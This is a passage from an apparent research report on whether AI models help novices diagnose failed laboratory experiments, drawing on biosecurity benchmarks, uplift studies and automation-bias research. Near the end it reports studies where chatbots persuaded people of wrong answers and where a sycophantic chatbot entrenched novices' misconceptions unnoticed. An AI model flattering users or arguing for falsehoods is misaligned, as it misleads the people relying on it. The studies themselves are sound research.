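Two other tests give a rough idea of whether AI diagnosis gets worse outside published work. Both use laboratory protocols, the written methods for experiments, and describe a failure caused by a deliberate mistake. The model has to explain the problem without being given a list of possible answers.

*LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024) introduced ProtocolQA as part of a set of 2,457 questions meant to test the tasks that research requires, not just knowledge. OpenAI rewrote 108 of ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones. They involve glaring errors in common published protocols. For its own TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI had scientists write down 52 protocols they had used and change several steps of any that came from a publication. The scientists then wrote three questions about each protocol, with subtler mistakes.

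| Test | Questions | Experts tested | Score of a strong expert (80th percentile) | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 36 | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| ProtocolQA, open questions | 108 | 19 | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12 | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra scored seven points lower on glaring errors in familiar, published protocols than on subtle errors in unpublished ones, though with this many questions the difference could easily be chance. The experts' scores differed much more, at 54% on the published protocols and 36% on the unpublished ones, which is mainly why Astra trails them on the first test and leads on the second. The groups of experts were small and the questions differ in other ways, but these results are some evidence against the idea that a model's diagnoses become much less accurate when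 it has no published text to rely on.

Astra gave a correct answer less than half the time on both tests. But these tests count only a single answer, while a novice with enough time and material could try the advice and ask again.

Astra beat the expert mark on three of its four tests of laboratory skill (on the Gryphon questions, after the adjustment for refusals). OpenAI uses these results to make decisions, and it treats the model as High in biology as a precaution. It says uplift studies in real laboratories could eventually change that conclusion.

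### Data that nobody has tidied

Benchmark questions usually contain the relevant facts and little else, whereas real evidence is messier. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, and that tests built from the images in scientific papers may miss these difficulties. In November 2026, the company released BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks from real experiments. The model receives raw images and instrument readings, and has to interpret them, find errors and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion.

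On a test designed by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%, both at a high reasoning setting, according to *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech. The two models are only a few points apart on the virology test. OpenAI also made both models, so an outside check of the 23-point gain would be useful. If the gain is real, it matters for novices who can't interpret raw results and need a model to do it for them.

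OpenAI warns that better scores do not make the model's judgement reliable enough for a laboratory. It says the model is weak at reading images, checking controls, and taking an experiment's context into account. In one task, Astra correctly saw two different patterns in an image but matched them to the wrong samples, so it selected the wrong sample. In another, it missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high.

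The weakness with controls is probably the most serious for troubleshooting. A control is a sample whose result the scientist knows in advance, so an unexpected control result is often the first sign that the experiment has failed. A model that overlooks that result may give a sensible interpretation of worthless data, and a novice is unlikely to catch the mistake.

### What novices got from the models

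The largest study of novices on this kind of written task is *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. It had 57 participants in two groups. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. They worked on longer computing and design tasks, usually one each, either with AI throughout or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks. The AI group could use several models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

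Novices with AI succeeded roughly three and a half times as often as those without it, which is a large difference. The paper's headline figure, that they were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is higher because it is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores.

| Test | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | Models alone |
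|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 28% | 22% | 44% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41% | 31% | 41% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25% | 33% | 49% |

(The figures for models alone are SecureBio's score for o3 on the virology test, the average of several models on the pathogen test, and the best model's score on the molecular biology test.)

The novices' win over the experts means less than it seems to because the experts worked under tighter restrictions. They had at most 30 minutes per question and could not use AI or ask a colleague, although a virologist with a failing experiment would normally ask one. The novices had longer, since the researchers recorded their progress every 30 minutes, according to Scale Labs' summary of the study. The comparison shows that a novice with AI can answer a written question better than a specialist working alone with little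 time.

The scores on the virology test also come from only ten people, some of whom may have evaluated AI models before. Novices without AI scored just 5% partly because SecureBio had removed the questions that non-experts could answer with a web search. The remaining questions are a fair test of whether AI helps where the internet does not, but they can't show how often novices run into such problems.

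Still, the virology result is evidence against a strong version of the sceptics' case. The questions were about failed experiments and required practical experience, yet people with no background in biology answered more than five times as many correctly with AI as without it. Assuming six statements per question, the share of statements they judged correctly rose from about 61%, not far above guessing, to about 81%.

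The written answers provide limited evidence of how AI helped. The researchers used a model to classify them and estimated that AI raised the share that corrected a major error by 37 percentage points, with a wide interval of 6 to 67. Participants mostly valued the explanations and the help with finding information, and only 12% rated error detection as the most useful kind of help.

### When both groups had the key paper

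AI did not help novices on one of the eight tests, an expert-level design task called Long-Form Virology. The researchers gave every participant the published paper describing the method underlying the task. Novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The researchers attribute this to the paper, which participants could read instead of searching for the right literature. People without AI no longer had to find the method, which is where AI would have helped them most. The models had not received the paper and had to find sources themselves, so on this task the people without AI may have had better information than the models. The result is also less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

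This exception could matter a great deal for off-script work, because if AI helps novices mainly by finding the right document, it should be of little use when no document covers the failure. The virology test suggests that AI can still help in such cases, since it helped considerably on questions that web searches had failed to answer. A model can evidently combine scattered information that a beginner would never assemble. But Long-Form Virology suggests that a benefit from AI can disappear when novices have the right instructions, so a trial that keeps to the script could miss uplift.

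### What the novices lost

Novices with AI help scored 28% on the virology test. They could have expected to score about 44% by copying each question into o3 and submitting its answer. Researchers call this a failure of elicitation, meaning that the novices did not get the best help the AI could give.

Part of the loss probably came from distrust. Among participants with AI, 83% tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Checking makes sense when a model is wrong more than half the time, but it helps only if people can tell right answers from wrong ones, and the participants had trouble with that. When they said they were completely certain, those with AI were right about 45% of the time, and those without it about 35%.

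Strict marking makes the loss look bigger than it was. A novice who accepts five of the model's six correct judgements but overrules the other gets no credit for the question. If every question had six statements, a fall from 44% to 28% in questions answered correctly would correspond to a fall from 87% to 81% in statements judged correctly. Participants' choice of model may also explain some of the gap, since they had several to choose from and did not know which was best.

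Novices working with AI sometimes do as well as or better than the AI alone. On the pathogen test, they matched the average model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, they scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. The researchers take this as a sign that going back and forth with a model helps on open-ended problems. However, this evidence is weak, because a few participants had found questions from that test posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

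This kind of loss is recoverable, because the model could already produce the right answer. Rodriguez and colleagues found in the transcripts from the laboratory trial that newer models also cope better with badly written prompts. A better interface could ask the user for missing details or show the model's confidence level, and people may learn when to trust the model. The 2025 figures are therefore more likely to understate than overstate what novices could do on written tasks with current models.

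Better elicitation can recover performance in this way only up to roughly the model's own score on a question that an expert wrote. The participants did not have to work out that something was wrong or decide what to tell the model, but at the bench they would have to do both.

### From a written question to a failing experiment

SecureBio anticipated the objection that asking such detailed questions already takes expertise. It partly agrees, but replies that tutorials, manuals and AI models can bring a beginner to the point where they get stuck. This is a reasonable answer for background knowledge, but less so for the details of a particular experiment. The SecureBio virologist who wrote the reply recalls getting help as a doctoral student by showing colleagues images, sharing notebook pages and describing possible next steps, but a student who can do that has already done much of the diagnosis.

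By the time a failure becomes a benchmark question, an expert has noticed it, picked out the relevant facts and put them into words. Novices who rely on the model's judgement have to do all three themselves.

An experiment from Gamow Labs, a company that makes biological data for AI developers, shows most clearly why picking out the facts matters. In *LabBench* (unrelated to LAB-Bench), Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records leading up to 20 real laboratory decisions, without pointing out which evidence mattered. The agents had to commit to a next step, and the researchers compared their answers with what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria. Across all the agents, the pass rate was 47% for criteria about identifying something, but only 21% for those about choosing or ranking options.

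The researchers then selected five decisions that every agent had got wrong and added a one-sentence hint to each task. The hint pointed Astra to evidence it already had, or to a better way of weighing it, without giving the answer. In one case, all the agents had judged a measurement by its peak, so the hint was to consider its whole shape. Astra got all five decisions right, and its average score on those tasks rose from 33% to 64%.

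Reilly and colleagues ran each hinted task only once and chose tasks that Astra had failed, so some scores might have improved on a second run anyway. The company also has a commercial interest, since it sells data for training models on such decisions. But all five results reversed, which is hard to attribute to luck. The model apparently had the knowledge and needed a hint to use it.

Someone who knew the right answer wrote those hints. An experienced scientist might give a similar hint without thinking, by mentioning only the odd shape. A novice would be more likely to report the peak or send everything. This is a plausible reason for people with some training to get more out of AI than beginners do, as Moulange suspects, although nobody has tested it by comparing the hints each group gives.

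Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a model diagnoses 60% of failures when the user's message contains the decisive fact, and 20% when it doesn't. If the user includes that fact with probability $p$, the model is right with probability

$$0.2 + 0.4\,p$$

A benchmark question always includes the fact needed for the diagnosis, and the model scores 60%. A trained user who includes it nine times in ten gets a correct diagnosis 56% of the time, and a novice who includes it three times in ten gets one 32% of the time. If the model began asking for the missing fact, and the novice then supplied it seven times in ten, the novice would get a correct diagnosis 48% of the time. That would close most of the gap between the novice and the trained user with no change in the model's knowledge of biology.

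Asking for details works only after someone has noticed a problem. AI can now do some of the noticing, at least where there is a correct version to compare with. GPT-6 Astra identifies mistakes in assembled IKEA furniture from a single photograph about 80% of the time, compared with 28% for the best model of November 2025, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026). Someone who has put a panel in backwards could find out by taking a picture, without first suspecting a mistake. But a finished shelf has one right form, which the manual shows, while an experiment under unfamiliar conditions may have no such picture.

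AI Scientists' Last Exam, a benchmark from November 2026, comes closer to that situation. DeepTech reports that an international team connected seven models to automated laboratories. The models proposed harmless chemical mixtures, machines prepared them, and the models received the results. In some runs, the equipment began measuring out liquids inaccurately partway through, and nobody told the model. The models got back to the target in 12 of the 20 runs in which this fault had a real effect.

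In one run, Claude repeated an old recipe, saw a clearly different result and concluded that the system had changed. But it kept mixing data from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round. Kimi also noticed that its results no longer agreed, but attributed this to noise and never recovered. Gemini, which had been the best at finding recipes when nothing was wrong, did not recover in any of its three runs. Three runs are too few to rank a model, but the results show that a model can be good at a task and still handle a hidden fault badly.

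The team's other results are a reason not to rely on simulations. GPT-5.5 scored 90.7 for finding recipes in simulation but 16.5 on the real equipment. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in a simulated laboratory that OpenAI has recently begun using, which requires the model to recover from mistakes over several weeks of simulated work.

The automated laboratories also made failures easier to notice than they would be for a novice, because the model received a measurement of its target outcome after every round. The two people at Los Alamos who finished their task without making the product had no such measurement, so a better diagnosis would not have helped them. An assistant might have helped by telling them to test the product before moving on.

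## Do people notice when automated advice does not fit?

The sceptics conclude that a novice cannot tell good AI advice from bad. Hardly anyone has tested this at a laboratory bench, but researchers have for decades studied how people use automated advice in other kinds of work. They use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept such advice without checking it enough. People in these studies often miss the machine's mistakes, as the sceptics would expect. But many of them were professionals with years of practice, so experience protects people less than the sceptics assume.

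### Pilots and an uncertain forecast

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots with an average of 9,300 commercial flight hours to reroute simulated flights around bad weather. All the pilots had the same maps and forecasts, but each group of ten used a different version of the planning software. One version only let pilots draw routes themselves. Another also let them ask the computer for a route. The last suggested a route as soon as each problem appeared, although pilots could still ask for others or draw their own.

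The software treated weather forecasts as certain, and the researchers chose one of the four problems because this flaw would produce bad advice there. In that problem, the computer automatically suggested a route between two severe thunderstorms in Texas, which could easily have grown and merged.

| Software | Chose the bad route | Worked out routes in more than one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot draws every route | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
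| Pilot can ask for a route | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Computer shows a route at once | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With so few pilots, a gap of one against four could easily be chance. The last column is more surprising, because the pilots who saw a suggestion at once explored the most alternatives and still chose the bad route most often. Several of them plotted the better route to the west but rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence near the end. They then chose the computer's route without examining it as closely. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues therefore think blind trust is too simple an explanation.

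The statistical evidence of how the software changed what pilots thought about was clearer on an easier problem. A storm lay across the planned route, and every pilot went north of it. Of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions, 18 took the computer's route, which passed close to the storm. Of the ten who drew their own, two chose that route and six stayed further away. Pilots drawing a route had to choose each leg, so they zoomed in on the point where the flight would turn along the edge of the storm, and they began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Pilots who were given a finished route mostly looked at it on a map of the whole country and saw that it missed the storm.

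Both routes were acceptable that time, so nobody made a mistake. But making a plan evidently brings up the facts that might make someone doubt it, and a person who receives a finished plan may never see them. A novice who asks a chatbot for a complete protocol is in the same position. The designers had a similar lapse, since they expected the software to make pilots forget that forecasts are uncertain but did not foresee it happening on this problem.

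The computer's suggestions also prevented mistakes. On another problem, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and burned 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the wind map. Of the 20 who could get suggestions, 19 took the better route north.

### More automation, worse failures

Layton and colleagues' results fit a broader pattern. In 2014, researchers pooled 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. As automation increased, people did better in normal use (an average correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) and worse after the automation broke down (−0.34).

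The harm seemed greatest where the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. For example, an assistant might go from telling a baker that the dough is colder than the recipe assumes to telling the baker to wait another hour, so the baker no longer has to think about temperature. In experiments that included this shift, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but that figure came from only two experiments.

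These results apply more to losing an assistant than to getting bad advice from one, because a breakdown in these experiments meant that the automation stopped and the person had to do the task by hand. The researchers counted following wrong advice as a loss of awareness of the situation. Of the 11 experiments that measured awareness, five found that it got worse with more automation, four found no change and two found that it improved.

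Most participants were students. The three experiments with experts showed the same general trade-off, though three are too few to rule out a benefit from expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use experiments like these to predict performance in a complex workplace, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. If they are right, the trade-off is a reason to test what happens when an AI fails, but evaluators cannot use it to estimate how much worse novices would do.

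### Consultants who could have solved the problem themselves

Unlike flight-planning software, generative AI will answer almost any question and give reasons. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some could use GPT-4, and some could use GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing prompts.

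About half the consultants worked on developing a new shoe, a task that suited GPT-4. Those with AI completed more of the work, worked faster and produced answers that graders rated about 30% higher. The other 373 had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most growth potential. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong answer if someone just pasted in the material. The case's spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the notes from interviews with company insiders changed the conclusion.

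| | Correct | Time compared with no AI | Coherence of the written advice, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 18% less | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and the introduction | 60% | 30% less | 7.3 |

AI helped on one task and did harm on the other, so its benefit reversed rather than just disappearing. Judging by the group without AI, about five in six of the consultants would have found the right answer alone, but many did not use that skill to check an answer they already had. The introduction to prompting did not help and may have made things worse, although the difference between the two AI groups was only marginally significant.

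The graders, some of them consultants at the same firm, did not know the correct answer. They rated advice written with AI as more coherent, even when comparing only wrong answers. A manager reading these reports would therefore have had more trouble spotting a mistake made with AI than one made without it.

The model dates from April 2023, and current models would probably solve this case. The fall of 19 percentage points, averaged over the two AI groups, therefore doesn't show how often today's models mislead people. But the researchers deliberately chose a task the model would fail, so they were measuring what people do with a wrong answer. That finding would be out of date only if users had become warier or models had become better at flagging uncertain answers.

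A trial with novices might find a smaller fall in success rates than one with experts, even if novices are just as easily misled, because wrong advice can only take away successes that people would otherwise have had. If 10% of novices could solve a problem alone, AI could lower their success rate by at most 10 points, even if every novice followed the bad advice. The others would still lose time and materials by following it.

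### Knowing what a good result looks like

Everyone in the consultants' experiment was skilled. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) compared people whose jobs were closer to the task with people whose jobs were further from it. The researchers recruited 78 employees of IG Group, a British online trading firm: 12 who wrote articles for its website, 26 marketing specialists who did not, and 40 technology specialists, such as software developers. Everyone planned and then wrote an article, and the researchers randomly gave some of them an AI tool built for the company. Executives rated the work from 1 to 5. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) reports these average ratings.

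| | Planning, without AI | Planning, with AI | Writing, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

With AI, all three groups planned about equally well, and the marketers wrote almost as well as the writers. The technology specialists' writing did not improve. Their scores with and without AI differed by 0.04, which is negligible in either direction. They scored 3.42 without AI, but *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, a Harvard Business School article by Ben Rand (2026), gives 3.42 as their score with AI, so one account may have swapped the two figures.

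According to Harvard Business Review, many of the technology specialists pasted the AI's text into their articles unchanged because they could not judge what to keep. If so, the tool would score about 3.4 by itself, and the marketers' extra half a point came from their editing. The marketers did not write such articles for a living, but a former IG executive said that they "knew what good content looked like". People can often recognise a good result before they can produce one. The marketers' result supports Moulange's suspicion that AI is most helpful to people with some training, and suggests that the training need not be in the task itself.

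The groups were small. If half of the 12 writers had AI, their average comes from about six people. The researchers also designed the experiment in 2024, and a current model would probably write a better article, so pasting its text unchanged would earn a higher score. The technology specialists failed to improve a dull article, which is different from failing to notice a false instruction. The two failures are related, but the first is easier to fix with a better model.

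### More sceptical or more discerning?

Experts seem to follow wrong advice less often than novices. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which novices relied on AI too much and experts too little. Wrong recommendations misled novice radiologists more easily than experienced ones. But experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, and those who dismissed the AI were more likely to get the diagnosis wrong.

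In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 models gave a verdict on each example, and the researchers arranged for four in every 20 verdicts to be wrong. When participants saw only the verdict, the tutors accepted 66% of the wrong ones and the others accepted 75.5%. Training appears to have helped, but the tutors may simply have rejected more advice of every kind, which the paper's figures make it possible to check.

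The tutors also rejected more of the correct verdicts, though. The paper's averages imply the following rates.

| | Rejected wrong verdicts | Rejected correct verdicts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tutors | 34% | 21% | 13 points |
| Others | 25% | 13% | 11 points |

Both groups were somewhat more likely to reject the AI's verdict when it was wrong, and by almost the same margin. The tutors were more sceptical overall, but this did not help them because the AI was usually right. They judged about 70% of the examples correctly, compared with about 74% for the other group. Accepting every verdict would have given a score of 80%.

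This is a weak test of expertise because the tutors were no better than the others without AI either, and everyone had first completed a short course on effective praise. The examples the AI judged wrongly were hard, and both groups got slightly more than half of them wrong without AI. A wrong verdict raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points for the tutors and 22 for the others, so most of the errors would have happened anyway.

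Studies should still measure how well people tell good advice from bad. A novice who refused all advice would avoid every one of the AI's mistakes but get no help from it. A test of whether people notice bad advice therefore has to include good advice too, and count how often they reject each.

### Why wrong advice goes unnoticed

To notice that advice is wrong, people need something to compare it with, such as the answer they expected or the result of acting on the advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied both in experiments with undergraduates.

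Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. The model was right on all of the first four questions for some participants and wrong on all four for others. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the model always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The table gives the share of participants who ended up agreeing with it.

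| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of the fifth answer, saw correct answers | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of the fifth answer, did not see them | 90% | 89% |
| Sure of the fifth answer, saw correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Sure of the fifth answer, did not see them | 38% | 48% |

(In the last two rows, the participant's original answer was always correct and the model's always wrong.)

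Participants who never saw the correct answers placed equal trust in a model that had been wrong four times and one that had been right four times. In the second experiment, they followed the bad model's advice even though they afterwards rated it as having made somewhat more mistakes, with an average of 4 on a seven-point scale against 3 for the good one.

Participants' own expectations gave them some protection against false arguments. The first conversation was always about a question on which the participant felt confident. In it, participants came to agree with the model 84% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, compared with 57% when it was wrong. On questions where participants were unsure, true and false arguments were about equally persuasive. A novice asking about an unfamiliar procedure is nearly always unsure, and so would lack this protection.

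The way advice is worded also affects whether people reject it. Jones and colleagues gave some participants a bare message naming the answer and others a full conversation. On the question they were most confident about and had got right, 17% of those who saw the bare message switched to the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect when GPT-4's wrong verdicts came with a written explanation. The tutors accepted 75% of these verdicts, compared with 66% without an explanation, and the others accepted 80%, compared with 75.5%. These results suggest that a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer harder to reject, at least for someone who cannot check the reasons either, so asking for one may not help a careful user catch the error.

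Jones and colleagues instructed the models in their experiments to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to give false information. An assistant that made an honest mistake would probably express some doubt, so the rates in the table are likely higher than they would be in ordinary use. The first experiment used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, but a newer model would presumably argue at least as well. None of the experiments compared novices with experts.

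A chatbot can also mislead people by agreeing with them. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, gave novices a problem-solving task and one of two chatbots. One was sycophantic, meaning it tended to endorse whatever the user already believed. The other was less agreeable and corrected misconceptions. Novices who used the sycophantic chatbot became more attached to their misconceptions, relied on unhelpful answers and did worse than those who used the other one. They mostly did not notice that their chatbot was flattering them.

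This could be a particular problem in troubleshooting, because people who report a failure often include a guess about its cause. A baker might write that the loaf collapsed and that the yeast was probably old. If the chatbot agrees, the baker seems to have a second opinion, when the chatbot has only repeated the baker's guess. Asking for possible causes before suggesting one would help, but a novice has to know to do this.

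### When the loaf collapses

The best objection to all this is that physical work produces visible results. A novice can miss the flaws in a badly argued essay but will see that a loaf has collapsed, however well the chatbot explained its advice. So novices may learn that something is wrong without knowing why, and can ask again or try something else.

Jones and colleagues' results lend this some support. Once participants could see the correct answers, four mistakes were enough to make most of them resist a bad adviser on a question they felt sure about. They did not need to understand physics better to do so. But the feedback was unusually good. It was immediate and unambiguous, and because there were only two options, learning that one was wrong revealed the right one. Even with this feedback, 61% followed the bad adviser when they were unsure. At a lab bench, a result may take weeks,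 and a failure does not show which of many steps caused it.

It may not even show whether the advice was at fault. Suppose that an AI's instructions are wrong 20% of the time and that wrong instructions always fail. With correct instructions, a person still fails a share $f$ of attempts through poor technique. After $n$ failures in a row with the same instructions, the chance that the instructions are wrong is

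$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8f^n}$$

If the novice fails half the time with good instructions and a skilled worker fails one time in ten, the chances are as follows.

| Failures in a row | Novice | Skilled worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| One | 33% | 71% |
| Two | 50% | 96% |
| Three | 67% | Over 99% |

Both people in this example reason perfectly and know equally little about why the procedure works. The skilled worker identifies bad advice sooner only because there are fewer other likely explanations for a failure. Manual technique therefore makes a faulty procedure easier to recognise, though it does not help correct it. A novice with time for only two attempts would end with even odds that the advice was bad.

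This may partly explain why so many people in Hong and colleagues' trial kept to an unworkable DNA plan until the end. Beginners have good reason to blame their own technique, and a chatbot that has just given confident instructions is unlikely to say unprompted that the instructions were the problem.

Novices can get some of the skilled worker's advantage by testing their technique separately. A baker whose new recipe has failed three times could use the same oven to bake a loaf from a recipe known to work. If that loaf comes out well, the new recipe is the most likely cause of the failures. Scientists run controls for the same reason. An AI could suggest such a test without knowing what had gone wrong, and the novice could carry it out without understanding the original procedure. The test needs a result that the novice can read, though, and the two people at Los Alamos who unknowingly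 made nothing did not have one.

### Rarer mistakes are harder to catch

Better models will make fewer mistakes, but each remaining mistake may take longer to find. If instructions are wrong 2% of the time instead of 20%, three failures in a row raise the chance that they are wrong to only 14% for the novice in the example. A novice who goes on blaming poor technique would be right in six cases out of seven, and in the other would keep repeating a procedure that could never work.

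This matters more if the mistakes are concentrated in unusual situations. Suppose an assistant is wrong 2% of the time on routine questions and 30% of the time on failures that no document explains. A novice who has used it for months on routine work will expect it to be right. When a new kind of problem comes up and the suggested fix fails once, the novice will put the chance of bad advice at about 4%, while the true figure is 46%.

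People can have good reason to trust an assistant on routine work, but that trust can still be a poor guide to what the assistant will do when the work stops being routine. In these studies, the flight-planning software gave acceptable advice on three of its four problems, and nothing on the screen marked the other one as different. GPT-4's text was as fluent about the brands it got wrong as about the shoes.

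## Does working with AI build or prevent the ability to adapt?

A person with reliable technique can tell sooner than a beginner that an AI's instructions are at fault, so it matters how months of working with an AI affect people's own skill. Working with an AI could harm that skill in two ways. Skilled people may get worse because they stop practising, which is called deskilling. Beginners may never become skilled, because the AI does the parts of the work that would have taught them.

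Novices have no skill to lose, but relying on AI may keep them from developing it. This matters most when the AI is unavailable or wrong, because the novice then has little to fall back on. Research on skill loss is still useful because it shows which abilities need regular practice, and a novice who leaves those to an AI is unlikely to develop them.

### What experienced people forget

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, wrote in *Ironies of Automation* that operators lose the fine timing manual control requires when they only monitor an automated industrial plant and take over when something goes wrong. When they step in and get a strange reading, they cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged their last action. Novices have the same trouble telling bad instructions from their own bad technique, so lack of practice can put an expert back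 in something like a beginner's position.

The operators' understanding of the plant fades too. Bainbridge thought that people develop such knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on what worked, and that those taught only in a classroom would not understand or remember much of it. Written procedures cannot cover every event, so employers expect operators to fill the gaps. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then count on them to "provide intelligence".

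She also expected the problem to grow. The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, and the plants depended on that experience, which later operators would never have. A novice who starts out with a chatbot is in the same position as those later operators.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested part of this argument in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They had 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, although only two said they ever practised with all the automation off. They did much worse when navigating without the flight computer. They could still work the older equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next, and only one completed the exercise without a significant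 error.

The researchers also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and then made three instruments fail. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Found the cause | Strayed off course or altitude, or triggered a stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
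| Heading indicator off | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| All airspeed readings false | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Pilots noticed 47 of the 48 failures and found the cause of 37, but in 33 cases the aircraft had strayed or come close to a stall. These experts had little trouble noticing failures but struggled to work out what the readings meant and act in time.

The study has no comparison group of pilots who had always flown by hand and no results from earlier in these pilots' careers, so it does not show that they had once been better. For evidence of decline, Casner and colleagues rely on a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying and tested them again after four months. Hand skills survived well, but thinking skills deteriorated significantly. Together, the two studies suggest that diagnosis takes more practice to maintain than hand skills do. A novice who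 relies on an AI's judgement never practises diagnosis.

Seven of the 16 pilots said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three failures no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures. If so, it builds routine expertise in those failures but not the ability to deal with others. With so few pilots, though, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

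### Did three months of AI make doctors worse?

The best-known evidence of deskilling by modern AI comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced a system for marking possible growths on the doctor's screen. The centres then used the system on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. All 19 doctors were experienced and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

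The fall of six percentage points has a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The before-and-after design is a weakness because other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the start of 2022, and the centres used the free time to see more people from their waiting lists. They carried out 795 of the relevant examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with and without AI. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the new patients may have differed in unrecorded ways. Detection rates also fell furthest at the centres where they were highest at the start, as expected if those high rates were partly luck.

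The results with AI are another reason for doubt. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used AI. This was also below the 28.4% they had found without it earlier, although the difference was not statistically significant. In pooled trials, AI raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points. Doctors who had lost skill might do worse even with AI, but a change in the patients would lower the rates both with and without AI, without any loss of skill.

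Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and focused when working without AI. Such a lapse, unlike forgotten knowledge, might disappear after a few weeks of unaided work.

A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline. It followed doctors at a single centre for three years and analysed 4,712 examinations, half of them without AI. In the unaided examinations, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving, and weaker ones stayed about the same. This study was not randomised either, and its team included developers of the AI system.

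*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, wrongly says that the Polish decline occurred especially among less experienced doctors. Everyone in the Polish study was highly experienced, and Okumura and colleagues excluded examinations by novices, so neither study shows what AI does to a doctor who is still learning.

### Pupils and programmers who lost their AI

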